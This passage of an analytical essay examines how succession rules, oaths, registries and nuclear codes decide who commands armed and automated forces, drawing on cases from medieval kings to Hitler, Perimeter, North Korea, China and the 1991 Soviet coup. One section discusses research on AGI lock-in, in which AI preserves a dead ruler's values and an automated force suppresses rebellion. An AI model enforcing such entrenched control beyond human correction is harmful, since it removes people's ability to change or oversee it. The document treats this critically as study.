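Europe's monarchies provide the largest test of the argument that naming an heir endangers a ruler, and they complicate it. *Delivering Stability* (2014), by Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell, covers 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Kings who followed primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, were deposed less often than kings who came to power by election or under other rules, even though everybody knew the heir from his birth. The paper explains this with a point Tullock had made. An eldest son is usually a generation younger than his father, so he can wait, and he can't easily lose his place while waiting. The elite also know whom to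 back when the king dies. *Leader Succession and Civil War* (2020), a later article by Kokkonen and Sundell, examines natural deaths of kings, which unrest could not have caused. The risk of civil war rose substantially after such deaths, but hereditary succession reduced the danger.

The result may overstate the effect of primogeniture, because orderly kingdoms may have found it easier to adopt. It also doesn't carry over neatly to a party-state. A king's son owed his position to birth, which his father could not easily revoke, whereas a party leader's chosen successor is often a colleague of similar age whom the leader can remove. The Chinese party's constitution of 1969 named Marshal Lin Biao as Mao's successor. Mao came to suspect him within about a year, and in September 1971 Lin died in a plane crash in Mongolia while fleeing China. The party accused him of plotting to kill Mao. Lin's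 son had discussed such plans, but historians still disagree about how much Lin knew.

Automation would change the crown-prince problem in two ways. An heir with a dormant key wouldn't need a large following for the machines to obey him, so a leader could deliberately keep him weak. But the leader's death would give the heir the entire force at once, which no heir to a human force could count on. His rivals would concentrate on getting his key removed while the leader was still alive, and they would spread whatever rumours helped.

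A leader could keep the heir's name secret. From 1723 the Qing emperors of China wrote the chosen son's name on a paper, sealed it in a box and placed it behind a plaque high in the Palace of Heavenly Purity. The emperor kept a second copy for comparison. Automated systems could do much the same by storing the heir's enrolment in encrypted form. Secrecy prevents the heir from building a following in advance, but the other contenders then first learn his name when the leader dies, which is when they have most reason to dispute it. 38 North's analysts doubted that such an arrangement could work for nuclear weapons. They thought North Korea would have to fix a line of succession beforehand and explain it to lower commanders, and that the person next in line would need deep knowledge of the force and to be in a different place from Kim. Each of those steps would draw attention to the heir and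 could encourage rivals to Kim.

### If insiders can hide the death

If the system's rules for recognising a death are vague, the people at the leader's bedside decide when he officially died. Until they announce his death, his authority remains in force and his token may still work.

The classic story is the historian Sima Qian's account of the death of China's First Emperor, on a tour of the provinces in 210 BC. In his account, the chief minister Li Si and the eunuch Zhao Gao hid the death, sent meals to the emperor's carriage as usual, and loaded a cart with salted fish to cover the smell. They then forged a letter ordering the emperor's eldest son Fusu, who was with a large army in the north, to kill himself. The army's general, Meng Tian, urged Fusu to ask for confirmation, but Fusu obeyed. Sima Qian wrote about a century later, under the dynasty that had replaced the First Emperor's.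 In a bamboo manuscript from around Sima Qian's time, the emperor approves the younger son who actually succeeded him. The story may be partly hostile invention, but its logic doesn't depend on every detail being true.

Because insiders could hide the leader's death, rivals would demand proof that he is alive, such as a meeting or a live broadcast. Before the death, everyone would compete for posts close to him, especially those of doctor, secretary and head of the household guard. A sick ruler who knew this might see fewer doctors than he should. Renewal timers limit the deception to the time before the next renewal is due, but if renewal requires only his token and passcode, the insiders can continue for weeks.

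### The oath that German soldiers swore to Hitler

Germany once bound its soldiers to a named leader in a similar way. Under an oath introduced in December 1933, soldiers swore to serve their people and fatherland. President Paul von Hindenburg died on 2 August 1934, and Hitler, already chancellor, took over the president's powers. That day soldiers began to swear unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler instead. The new oath included his titles of Führer and supreme commander but made no provision for his death.

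The oath had some of the effect the design promises. Many officers who despised Hitler by 1943 still gave it as a reason for not acting against him, though an oath is also a convenient excuse. When Claus von Stauffenberg and his fellow plotters tried to kill him on 20 July 1944, their first order to the army announced that the Führer was dead, because his death would release everyone else from the oath. In Berlin, Major Otto Ernst Remer sealed off the government quarter with his guard battalion on the plotters' instructions. The propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, then put him on the telephone to Hitler, who asked whether Remer recognised his voice. Remer did, and because of that call he turned his battalion against the plotters, despite the orders he had received through his chain of command.

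Hitler also had a named heir. A decree of June 1941 made Hermann Göring his successor, and his deputy if Hitler lost his freedom of action. On 23 April 1945, with Hitler surrounded in Berlin, Göring sent a telegram from Bavaria asking whether he should now take over. He wrote that if he had no answer by ten that night, he would assume that Hitler could no longer act. This was a sensible fallback rule, but an heir who asks whether the leader can still command has a hard time proving that he isn't trying to take power. Hitler's secretary, Martin Bormann, presented the telegram to Hitler as treason. Hitler stripped Göring of his offices, and the SS arrested him.

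In the will he signed on 29 April, Hitler gave the presidency and supreme command to Admiral Karl Dönitz and the chancellorship to Goebbels. He shot himself the next afternoon. That evening Bormann radioed Dönitz that he was the successor but did not mention that Hitler was dead, and Dönitz replied by pledging his loyalty to Hitler. Goebbels and Bormann spent the night trying to negotiate with the Soviet army, whose generals therefore knew of the death before the new head of state did. Dönitz did not receive clear word until the afternoon of 1 May. He then claimed, in his order to the armed forces, that the oath each soldier had sworn to Hitler now applied to him as Hitler's appointed successor.

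Nothing in the oath supported Dönitz's claim that it now bound soldiers to him, but most units obeyed him. They surrendered in northern Germany on 4 May and everywhere a few days later, although some troops in Bohemia kept fighting for several days. This is weak evidence that a personal oath can pass to a successor, because Dönitz was ordering men to stop a war that most of them wanted to survive. Machines would have checked only whether they held his key, and a unit cut off since early April would still have had Göring enrolled as the successor.

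### What the weapons do when nobody answers

Nuclear planners have worked hardest on the fallback rule, because an enemy who could disarm a country by killing its leader would be tempted to try. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, Soviet planners designed their forces and command system so that a strike would still be possible after a surprise attack. That effort included Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and that Western writers call the Dead Hand.

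David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how the Soviet system worked. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors then looked for the flashes, shocks and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while other equipment checked the links to the General Staff. If the system detected explosions and the links were dead, the power to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command missiles that would fly across the country, radioing launch orders to the surviving missiles. Engineers had considered a version without the officers, but the leadership did not adopt it. The system also allowed a Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning to wait, since retaliation no longer depended on his surviving.

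Perimeter never had to handle a succession. Three Soviet leaders died of illness between 1982 and 1985, but such deaths would not have triggered it because no warheads had exploded. Loss of contact with the leadership mattered only when there was independent evidence of an attack. An automated guard force has no equivalent evidence. When its leader goes silent, he may have had a stroke, or somebody may have cut the cable to set off the fallback. The Soviet officers would also have inherited their authority when nobody was competing for the party leadership.

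### What North Korea has put in writing

North Korea has published more than most states about what should happen to its nuclear weapons if its leader can't give orders. Press accounts have often combined the law on nuclear forces that its parliament adopted on 8 September 2022 with the constitution as revised on 23 March 2026.

North Korea's nuclear law says that if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance (Davenport 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). The same article, in the version TASS quoted, puts the nuclear forces under the "monolithic command" of the president of State Affairs, who has "all decisive powers" over them. A state nuclear command organisation, whose members he appoints, assists him from decision to execution.

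The constitution has a different rule in Article 89, which gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the country's top policy-making organ (Kim's state title, also translated as president of State Affairs). In the translation published in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), the article adds that he "may also delegate authority" to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. It has no clause on automatic strikes and doesn't require him to delegate, although the institute's own summary says he "should". South Korea's government released the revised text in May, and North Korea posted it in November. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* reports that the two versions largely match, and the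 differences it lists are in other articles.

The confusion started soon after the May release. *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reported that the constitution now required retaliation if Kim was assassinated. The headline of Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* also places the automatic clause in the constitution, though the article correctly attributes it to the law. Even the law doesn't mention Kim's death. Its automatic clause applies when a hostile attack endangers the command system, so Kim could die of a heart attack without triggering it, and an attack could trigger it while he was alive. The law separately permits, but does not require, nuclear use in five situations listed in CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, including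 an actual or imminent strike on the leadership.

Specialists disagree about how much authority has moved away from Kim. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence researcher, argued in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that it would be excessive to read the 2022 clause as delegation, and compared it with Perimeter. In 2022, 38 North's analysts thought the clause most likely meant an order prepared in advance, for set targets, which surviving leaders would not review. They found nothing in the law that passed launch authority to a successor. However, 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) treated the law as having already devolved authority, and concluded that Article 89 probably only publicised existing plans. The 2022 reading by 38 North fits the wording of the law better, because a plan fixed beforehand gives nobody else a decision to make. Park Won-gon, a professor in Seoul quoted in Kwon's *North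 Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* (2026), thinks Article 89 could let a nuclear response proceed even if Kim could not decide. That would involve delegation only if Kim had used the option to delegate, and no public source shows that he has.

Neither document binds the weapons to Kim by name. A 2013 law gave the decision to use them to the army's supreme commander. Jun Bong-geun writes in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that the 2022 law moved that decision to the president of State Affairs, but that command still belongs to one man and the command organisation that assists him will count for little. According to 38 North, the assembly still elects the president for a five-year term but can no longer remove him. Kim's death would test Jun's judgement, because nobody would hold the office that commands the weapons until the assembly elected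 a successor. If Kim had delegated authority before he died, and the delegation survived him, the appointed members of the command organisation would be the only people entitled to use the weapons. Any contender would therefore want a seat in that organisation before Kim died, which gives Kim good reason to keep its members weak.

### Iran after Khamenei

On 28 February 2026 Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about forty senior military officials, as Bulin recounts. Khamenei was commander-in-chief under the constitution, but Iran's forces kept firing missiles and drones after his death. The Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, had prepared for such a loss since the late 2000s by reorganising into provincial commands that could fight without central command. Their officers call this doctrine mosaic defence.

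The drawback of delegating in advance appeared within a day or so. After an attack on Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the government had not chosen the attack and that isolated units were acting on general instructions issued in advance. He had an obvious reason to blame the units, so his account does not prove that the centre had lost control. But it fits the expected result of such delegation, that forces survive their leader's death and his successors then struggle to restrain them.

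Under Iran's constitution, the president, the head of the judiciary and a senior cleric share the leader's duties until a clerical assembly elects a new one. An interim council can take over an office, but it can't withdraw orders from units it can't reach. Automated guards out of its reach would also keep following their standing orders, unless those orders had an expiry date. In Iran's case, foreign enemies killed the leader, which gave the survivors a strong reason to keep fighting on the same side. A fallback rule that spreads command among many units looks much riskier when the units might support different heirs.

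### Carrying out a dead man's wishes

Every fallback rule so far has eventually stopped working as its author intended, because circumstances changed and living people took over. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work people do could remove this limit. A state could use such AI to run and defend its institutions.

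Finnveden and colleagues argue that past rulers' projects ended because the rulers died, their heirs wanted other things, and their instructions were too short to cover new cases. A ruler with advanced AI could leave behind a system able to judge what he would have wanted. The system might have learned from a detailed record of his views or, if the technology ever allows it, might be a working emulation of his brain. Engineers could store exact copies in many places and repair any damage with error-correcting codes, so that its values did not change over time as human traditions do. If a working copy began to drift, other copies could compare it with the original and restart it. Finnveden and colleagues think the arrangement could last for millions of years, and plausibly far longer, if a loyal automated force suppressed rebellion and kept out foreign enemies.

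In North Korea, living heirs have been able to revise a dead leader's legacy. Kim Il Sung died in 1994, and the constitution later made him the country's eternal president. The revised preamble still makes "Kimilsungism-Kimjongilism" the sole guiding principle of the state, according to Pyongyang Examiner's translation, *Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)*. But his grandson has dropped the goal of reunification that Kim Il Sung made central, and according to the Institute for the Study of War, the founder's name now appears once in the constitution, down from 21 times in 2023. An AI system loyal to Kim Il Sung, with control of the army, might have stopped the revision.

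The argument that an AI could preserve a leader's wishes after his death depends on conditions that nobody has met. Engineers would have to be able to make the AI reliably pursue the values they intend, which is an unsolved problem, and there would have to be no outside power strong enough to overturn the result. The people who train and maintain the system in its first years would also have to put his wishes ahead of their own. They would be deciding what he would have wanted after he could no longer correct them, while every faction in the regime had its own view.

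## What happens if the systems answer to whoever holds an office?

Under office binding, a dead ruler's successor commands the force as soon as an official changes the entry in the registry. Nobody has to guess what the dead ruler would have wanted, and the successor can cancel his predecessor's standing orders, which avoids an argument like the one over Mao's instructions. Killing the ruler gains a plotter nothing unless he can also win the appointment. A party could also dismiss a living leader peacefully. If machines bound to Khrushchev's post had guarded him in 1964, his colleagues could have voted him out, changed the entry and retired him without the KGB chairman's help.

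China has come close once to having human forces answer to whoever holds an office. *After Xi*, a study by CSIS and the Lowy Institute written before Xi Jinping began his third term, counts his rise in 2012 as the party's only fully regular transfer of power. The party had picked him five years earlier, and Hu Jintao gave up the party leadership and the military chairmanship together. Ambitious officials could see roughly when the next vacancy would come, so they had a reason to wait for it.

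The study also helps explain why a ruler might dislike this design. It cites research by Alexandre Debs and H. E. Goemans, who found that 41 per cent of autocrats suffer exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office, compared with 7 per cent of democratic leaders. A ruler who retires from the post that commands the guards gives his successor the means to arrest him, so he may keep that post longer than any other.

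### A handover at noon

In the United States, command of nuclear weapons passes with the office of president. The Constitution ends a president's term at noon on 20 January, and the successor's term begins at the same moment. A military aide follows the president with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment. The president carries a card of codes to prove his identity to the officers who would transmit a launch order, but his authority to give that order comes from the office.

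Donald Trump skipped Joe Biden's inauguration in January 2021 and flew to Florida that morning. He was still president, so an aide carrying a nuclear briefcase went with him, while another aide waited near Biden in Washington with a second one. According to press reports at the time, Trump's launch codes stopped working at noon and Biden's became valid. Trump still disputed the election, but the transfer didn't require his consent or presence.

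A machine needs only a clock to apply half of this rule, because the outgoing president's certificate can expire at noon. The other half depends on someone entering the right name for the successor. Nobody could change the hour of the handover, so two weeks before the inauguration Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol and disrupted Congress as it counted the electoral votes that would settle who the successor was.

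The American arrangement also assumes that the office holder is fit to give orders. In August 1974, when Richard Nixon was under great strain and about to resign, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, doubted Nixon's fitness. By several accounts, Schlesinger told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to bring him any unusual order from the White House before anyone acted on it. Historians dispute how far down the chain this instruction went, and no law gave Schlesinger a veto over the president. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report in *Peril* (2021) that General Mark Milley, as chairman in January 2021, similarly told officers in the Pentagon's command centre to involve him if a launch order came.

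Both men were counting on officers to pause and make a telephone call. Machines bound to the presidency would have obeyed Nixon until his resignation took effect on 9 August. That would be dangerous if the president had lost his judgement, but it is also dangerous for officers to decide for themselves which of his orders count. Since 1967, the Constitution has let the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet declare the president unable to serve, though they have never done so. Congress decides if he objects.

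### When nobody has set the date

China's written rules leave much of the succession open if the leader dies suddenly. As CSIS and the Lowy Institute explain, only a full session of the Central Committee can elect the party's general secretary, who must already sit on the Politburo Standing Committee. The Central Committee also decides who sits on the Central Military Commission (CMC). Under the constitution, the vice-president immediately succeeds the state president, but the presidency is largely ceremonial, and the rules name no successor for the two more powerful posts, general secretary and CMC chairman.

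Under the party charter, the Politburo convenes the Central Committee and the general secretary convenes the Politburo, so when he dies, nobody has the duty to call the first meeting. Ajirotutu and colleagues add that the party requires its leaders to meet only in formal, recorded sessions, because a private gathering would arouse suspicions of factionalism. The first person to phone his colleagues therefore takes a risk, because anyone he leaves out can describe the gathering as a plot.

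The body that chooses the leader may not be the one named in the charter. The Politburo made Hua Guofeng chairman in 1976, and the Central Committee confirmed it only nine months later. CSIS and the Lowy Institute expect that the leaders would again bargain informally and bring the result to the Central Committee for approval. The designer of an automated guard would have to decide which body's choice the registry accepts. If the registry waits for a full session of the Central Committee, the post might stay empty for days. If it accepts the Politburo's decision, two dozen people gain a power that the charter gives to about two hundred.

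The official who keeps the registry also needs proof that the meeting took place and of what it decided. He might ask for signed minutes and the seal of the party's General Office, which handles its documents. Or he might wait for the evening news, in which case whoever controls the broadcaster could decide whom the guard obeys. Genuine documents can also contain false claims. In August 1991 the Soviet vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, signed a decree taking over the presidency, supposedly because Mikhail Gorbachev was too ill to serve. The Soviet constitution did transfer the president's powers to the vice-president if the president could not serve, but Gorbachev was well, and the plotters were holding him at his holiday house in Crimea. An official who checked only Yanayev's post, his signature and the legal ground would have given him command.

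Until the meeting decides, the force has either an interim commander or none. If the deputy takes over automatically, he can use the machines to influence the choice of a permanent successor. He might close the roads to members who would vote against him and describe this as a security measure. A designer could give him only defensive powers, but he could still seal a compound, because that looks defensive. Setting his certificate to expire after ten days would limit the damage, but he could still use the force to secure the succession in that time.

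Illness is harder still, because a sick leader keeps his office until someone removes him. China's vice-president can exercise the president's powers only "when so entrusted by the president", and a president in a coma cannot entrust them to anyone. Leonid Brezhnev declined for years before he died in office in 1982. Automated forces that answered to his office would have obeyed any order his staff persuaded him to sign.

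### Two meetings, two chairmen

In the imagined compound, suppose the party's charter copies China's and the drones obey whoever the registry lists as chairman of the commission. The leader died at 2:00 a.m. At 9:00 a.m., the vice-chairman gathers twelve members of the Politburo in its usual room, with its usual clerk and seal, and they appoint him chairman. At 6:00 p.m., the premier assembles 104 members of the Central Committee, more than half of them by video link, and they appoint the premier. Both men send their minutes to the registry and ask for a certificate.

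Each meeting has a flaw. The vice-chairman's meeting followed the familiar procedure, but the Politburo has no power to fill the post. The premier's meeting brought together the right body, but the Politburo had not convened it. The vice-chairman's count is also open to dispute. Twelve members are a majority of the 23 living Politburo members but only half of its 24 seats, so he is one short if the software still counts the dead man's seat.

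A drone can check whether the registry signed a certificate but not whether a meeting was lawful. The outcome therefore depends on how the designer set up the registry to handle a second claim to the office, a choice that may have seemed purely technical at the time.

If the first entry stands until somebody formally cancels it, the vice-chairman takes command because his entry came nine hours earlier. Contenders who know this rule will meet as early as they can, with the fewest people that might make the meeting valid. If the latest entry replaces the earlier one, as it does in an ordinary staff list, the premier takes command at six, the vice-chairman's friends file again at ten past, and the drones switch sides with each filing. If conflicting entries freeze the force, either man can disable it by filing a weak claim, which helps whoever has more soldiers.

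The registry may also split. Any serious system would run copies on several servers, so that one fire could not disable it. If the vice-chairman's people hold the server that feeds the compound and the premier's people hold the one that feeds the airport, the drones at each site receive a different chairman's certificate. Both certificates are valid, and the drones at either site cannot detect the conflict. The usual way to stop separated copies from accepting contradictory entries is to allow a change only when a majority of the servers agree, so the contenders would compete for physical control of the servers.

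A designer could avoid these problems by having Central Committee members sign the appointment with their own keys and having the registry count the signatures. Under that rule the premier's 104 members would prevail, whoever had called them together. But the guard would then depend on collective approval during a succession, when its obedience matters most, even if it obeyed a single office the rest of the time.

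The Chinese Communist Party has had two centres before. In 1935, during the Long March, the commander Zhang Guotao set up a rival party centre and declared himself its chairman. He had the larger army at the time, so the balance of troops would have favoured him. The Sunday Guardian recounts that Mao treated the rival centre as factionalism and that later military defeats weakened Zhang. Early in 1936, an envoy of the Communist International, the Moscow body whose authority both men recognised, backed Mao's side, and Zhang dissolved his centre that summer. A ruling party has no such outside authority to consult. CSIS and the Lowy Institute list contradictory accounts from different state organs among the signs that a succession in Beijing is going wrong.

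### Which office

Designers who make the systems answer to an office still have to choose which office, and in China that choice would several times have changed who the systems obeyed. The general secretary of the party, the chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC) and the president of the state each have a claim to command. The CMC is formally two commissions, one of the party and one of the state, which normally have the same members but change them on different dates.

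| Date | General secretary | Chairman, party CMC | Chairman, state CMC | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1989 | Zhao Ziyang | Deng Xiaoping | Deng Xiaoping | Yang Shangkun |
| January 1990 | Jiang Zemin | Jiang Zemin | Deng Xiaoping | Yang Shangkun |
| January 2004 | Hu Jintao | Jiang Zemin | Jiang Zemin | Hu Jintao |
| January 2005 | Hu Jintao | Hu Jintao | Jiang Zemin | Hu Jintao |
| January 2013 | Xi Jinping | Xi Jinping | Hu Jintao | Hu Jintao |
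| October 2026 | Xi Jinping | Xi Jinping | Xi Jinping | Xi Jinping |

In May 1989, machines bound to the general secretary would have obeyed Zhao, who would not enforce martial law, while machines bound to either the party or the state Central Military Commission (CMC) would have obeyed Deng, who ordered it. Deng was not general secretary in the 1980s, but he commanded the army as CMC chairman from 1981 to 1989. The party's 1982 charter required the chairman to be a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. When Deng left that committee in 1987, the party dropped the requirement so that he could remain chairman. The new leaders also secretly agreed to refer the most important questions to him, as Zhao told Gorbachev in May 1989.

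Jiang Zemin became general secretary in June 1989 and chair of the party's military commission that November. He handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao in November 2002 but stayed on as military chair until September 2004. CSIS and the Lowy Institute describe this as a power play that reduced Hu's authority. In March 2003, army delegates to the legislature joked about it with a pun on the Chinese characters for loyalty, which has one "centre" above a heart, and trouble, which has two.

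Human officers could manage this split by being polite to both men. An automated guard bound to the chairman would have obeyed only Jiang for almost two years, while Hu led the party without commanding the guard. A retiring ruler who fears his successor therefore has a good reason to give up the chairmanship last.

The table also shows a gap that recurs at handovers. The party changes its chairman first, and the state follows when the legislature next meets, usually in March. From September 2004 to March 2005, Hu chaired the party's commission while Jiang still chaired the state's. The same split occurred between Jiang and Deng in the winter of 1989–90 and between Xi and Hu in the winter of 2012–13. These gaps caused no trouble because everyone understood that the party's commission held the real authority. But a system programmed to obey the chairman named under the state constitution would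 have answered to the outgoing leader for several months each time.

### Does China's chairman system bind the army to the chair or to Xi?

Since Xi took power, China has put more weight on the office through what it calls the CMC chairman responsibility system. Officially, the chairman commands all the armed forces, makes the final decision on every major question of defence and runs the commission's work, while its other members assist him. The system has been in the state constitution since 1982, but many analysts believe that the vice-chairmen ran much of the army under Hu. Xi revived the principle at a military conference in 2014, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *중국군 2인자 장유샤의 몰락…시진핑 집중 체제에 도전했나*, which argues that it shifted authority over the army from the party towards Xi himself. The party wrote the system into its charter in 2017.

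The political scientist Holly Snape, in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, traces how Xi built it up over thirteen years through dozens of formal documents, study campaigns and disciplinary checks. In her account, it asserts who is in charge and also governs how decisions at the top are made and enforced.

On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. The next day, an editorial in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, said they had "seriously trampled upon and undermined the CMC Chairman Responsibility System", in the translation by the newsletter Sinocism. It also accused them of fuelling political and corruption problems that threatened the party's control of the army. ISDP's *When Loyalty Becomes Liability* finds this wording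 notably harsher than the statements about commission members who had fallen earlier.

Nobody outside the leadership knows what the two generals did. An analysis for the Jamestown Foundation connects the charge to disagreements with Xi over how to develop the military, citing later articles in the same newspaper. Saunders (2026), in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, writes that Xi had used the system to claim the right to make all military decisions but in practice respected many of the army's institutional interests. If so, senior officers had some room to argue with him, and the charge may mean they now have less.

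On paper, the system binds the army to an office. The rule refers to a chairman without naming one, so the next chairman should inherit the same powers. The official charge is that the generals harmed a system, which fits a rule that is supposed to outlast the man who now benefits from it. China Daily (2026) reports that the party's Central Committee decided to investigate them, so the formal authority for the purge also came from an institution.

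Other parts of party language attach loyalty to Xi personally. Since 2019 the "two safeguards" have required members to protect both Xi's position as the core of the party and the authority of the Central Committee. CSIS and the Lowy Institute quote Ding Xuexiang, then a Politburo member, as saying that the two were essentially one. While Xi holds every post, observers cannot tell from any order which loyalty is stronger. Deng's career suggests that personal standing can prevail. He remained the most powerful man in the country after he gave up his last post. In 1992 the army's political chief promised that it would "escort" the economic reforms Deng was promoting against more cautious colleagues, without waiting for word from Jiang, who then chaired the Central Military Commission.

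Under the chairman system, human soldiers formally answer to the office, but the rule's force seems so far to have depended on Xi himself. His successor would inherit the rule, but the generals might treat him as they once treated Hua. Machines built to obey the CMC chairman would obey a little-known successor as promptly as they obeyed Xi. The chair would therefore be worth far more to a man without military prestige, and the contest over it would probably be fiercer.

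The purge also left the office without an obvious deputy. According to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026), the commission has two active members, including Xi, down from seven. The other is Zhang Shengmin, who heads its anti-corruption work and has been a vice-chairman since October 2025. A second Jamestown Foundation article calls the commission arguably dysfunctional because neither man trained as a professional officer. If Xi died, no rule would make Zhang Shengmin acting chairman, and the commission would have no other active members to confirm him.

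Zhang Youxia formally remained a vice-chairman of the state commission for seven months after the investigation into him began, so a guard that accepted orders from vice-chairmen would have gone on accepting his. The legislature's standing committee voted him and Liu off the commission only on 28 August (Mahmud, *China removes 2 top generals from highest military body*, 2026). That vote did not cover the party's commission, according to RMF24's *Dymisje w chińskim wojsku. Najbliżsi współpracownicy Xi Jinpinga stracili stanowiska*. The Politburo approved their expulsion from the party and the army on 21 September (Xinhua, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military*, 2026).

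The remedy is to let someone suspend a credential before the formal dismissal. But whoever holds that power can lock a minister or a general out of the systems in a minute, without a vote. In the compound, if a friend of the premier could mark the vice-chairman as under investigation, the premier would not need to defeat him at a meeting.

### Do written succession rules prevent coups?

A regime that binds its guards to an office assumes that written rules can settle who holds it. In *Countering Coups*, political scientists Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein tested a version of that assumption for regimes with human armies. They compared dictatorships with and without institutional rules for replacing the leader and found that the rules reduced the likelihood of coup attempts. They argue that officials who expect a turn at the top have more to gain by waiting, which makes it harder for plotters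 to recruit them. Because calm regimes might be more willing to adopt such rules, Frantz and Stein also used instrumental variables, a technique that relies on variation in the rules unrelated to the risk of a coup.

Anne Meng's *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021) uses her own data on the constitutions of African autocracies to study handovers of power. Regimes that formally named the vice-president as successor were more likely to transfer power peacefully. She argues that a vice-president controls money and appointments, which discourages other factions from challenging him. Naming someone without that control did not help. In her book, which covers 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010, Meng found that weak leaders who built institutions of this kind faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer than those who did not.

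In a working paper on successions around the world between 1946 and 2015, Meng also found that having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful succession (summarised in New Economic School's *Anne Meng presented her paper “Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession”*). A party-state therefore cannot rely on its party in place of a clear rule about who comes next.

The most serious challenge to these results is that the causation may run the other way. In *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, Sharman (2023) used a machine-learning model to estimate the chance of a coup for 2,400 country-years, each covering one country in one year, across 103 countries. The higher the risk, the less likely an autocracy was to have a vice-president. He concludes that leaders who are already safe appoint successors, so the apparent protection may be spurious. The paper is a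 draft from his doctoral studies and examines only vice-presidents, and Frantz and Stein had tried to correct for this problem. Even so, his finding weakens the case for expecting a written rule to stabilize a regime already in danger.

When a ruler names a successor, the other contenders also learn that they have lost. In November 2017 Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe's president, dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, and seemed ready to promote his own wife. The army put Mugabe under house arrest about a week later. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession*, Lee (2026) builds a formal model around such rivals and argues that naming a successor usually destabilises a regime. By his count, autocracies had a formal successor in only about 21 per cent of the years from 1966 to 2023. If having a successor reliably protected rulers, one would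 expect more of them to name one, though they may misjudge their own interests.

Mexico's old ruling party found a compromise that suits a force that obeys whoever holds the office. Sharman describes how each president chose his successor from the cabinet near the end of his six-year term, keeping three or four ministers in contention until the last moment. The handover date was known in advance, but the successor's name came out too late for anyone to organise against him. Power changed hands peacefully eleven times between 1934 and 2000.

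A succession rule seems least necessary when a leader dies in office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's count showed that regimes usually survive such deaths, and *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that regimes fare worse after other kinds of exit. Part of that gap must exist because a ruler who keeps his post until he dies usually had a solid regime to begin with. A succession rule may therefore matter less for whether the regime survives his death than for preventing coups while he is alive and deciding which of his colleagues succeeds him.

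None of these studies includes a force that obeys an office automatically, and such a force could alter the mechanism Meng describes. The vice-presidents she studies deter rivals with resources they have built up over years. Like an heir with a dormant key, a deputy who inherited an automated guard would not need those resources, provided he was still deputy when the ruler died. Rivals could therefore dispute whether he still held the office, as Cameroon's new rules illustrate. In April 2026 its parliament brought back the post of vice-president and made its holder the successor if the president dies, resigns or becomes permanently incapable. According to African Law Matters' *Cameroon’s New Vice Presidency*, the president appoints the vice-president and can dismiss him. If a president with that power died, his staff could produce a backdated letter of dismissal. To detect this, an automated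 force would need signatures timestamped by a clock that nobody in the palace could set.

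## How much power do the keys and codes themselves give?

Writers on keys and codes often confuse three things: the right to give an order, the credential that proves that right, and the physical ability to carry the order out. The right comes from law, party rules or custom. The credential proves it to someone who cannot check it directly. A backdated letter of dismissal gives nobody the right to command, but a guard force that believed it was genuine would act on it. The physical ability lies with whoever operates the machines or leads the men. The chain of command ordinarily keeps all three in line. At 2:40 a.m. in the imagined compound they are separated, because the leader's right died with him, his secretary has the token, and a duty officer sits at the console that shuts the gates.

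The Soviet Union went through a real version of this in August 1991, with nuclear weapons.

### Gorbachev's briefcase

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior officials tried to remove President Mikhail Gorbachev, who was about to sign a treaty that would have loosened the Soviet Union. They included Vice-President Yanayev, the defence minister Marshal Dmitri Yazov, and Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB security service. The group sent visitors with demands to Foros, Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea. When he refused, the group kept him there while an Emergency Committee took charge in Moscow with Yanayev as acting president.

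Much of what outsiders know about the nuclear codes during those days comes from Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeniy Lisov, who prosecuted the plotters and published some of the testimony. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates the relevant chapter and compares it with other sources. Three men each had a briefcase terminal code-named Cheget: Gorbachev, Yazov and General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff. The terminal did not fire anything itself, but let its owner send an authorization over a special network to the military, who held the codes that unlocked the missiles.

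Nine General Staff officers had travelled to Crimea with Gorbachev's terminal. At 4:32 p.m., three of them were on watch in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from his house when their lines went dead and the television screen went blank. General Valentin Varennikov, who commanded the ground forces and had come with the plotters, sent for the senior officer, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov. Varennikov told him that the lines were supposed to be off for 24 hours and that the president knew all about it. When Kirillov asked a KGB general what was going on, the general told him to mind his own business and keep working.

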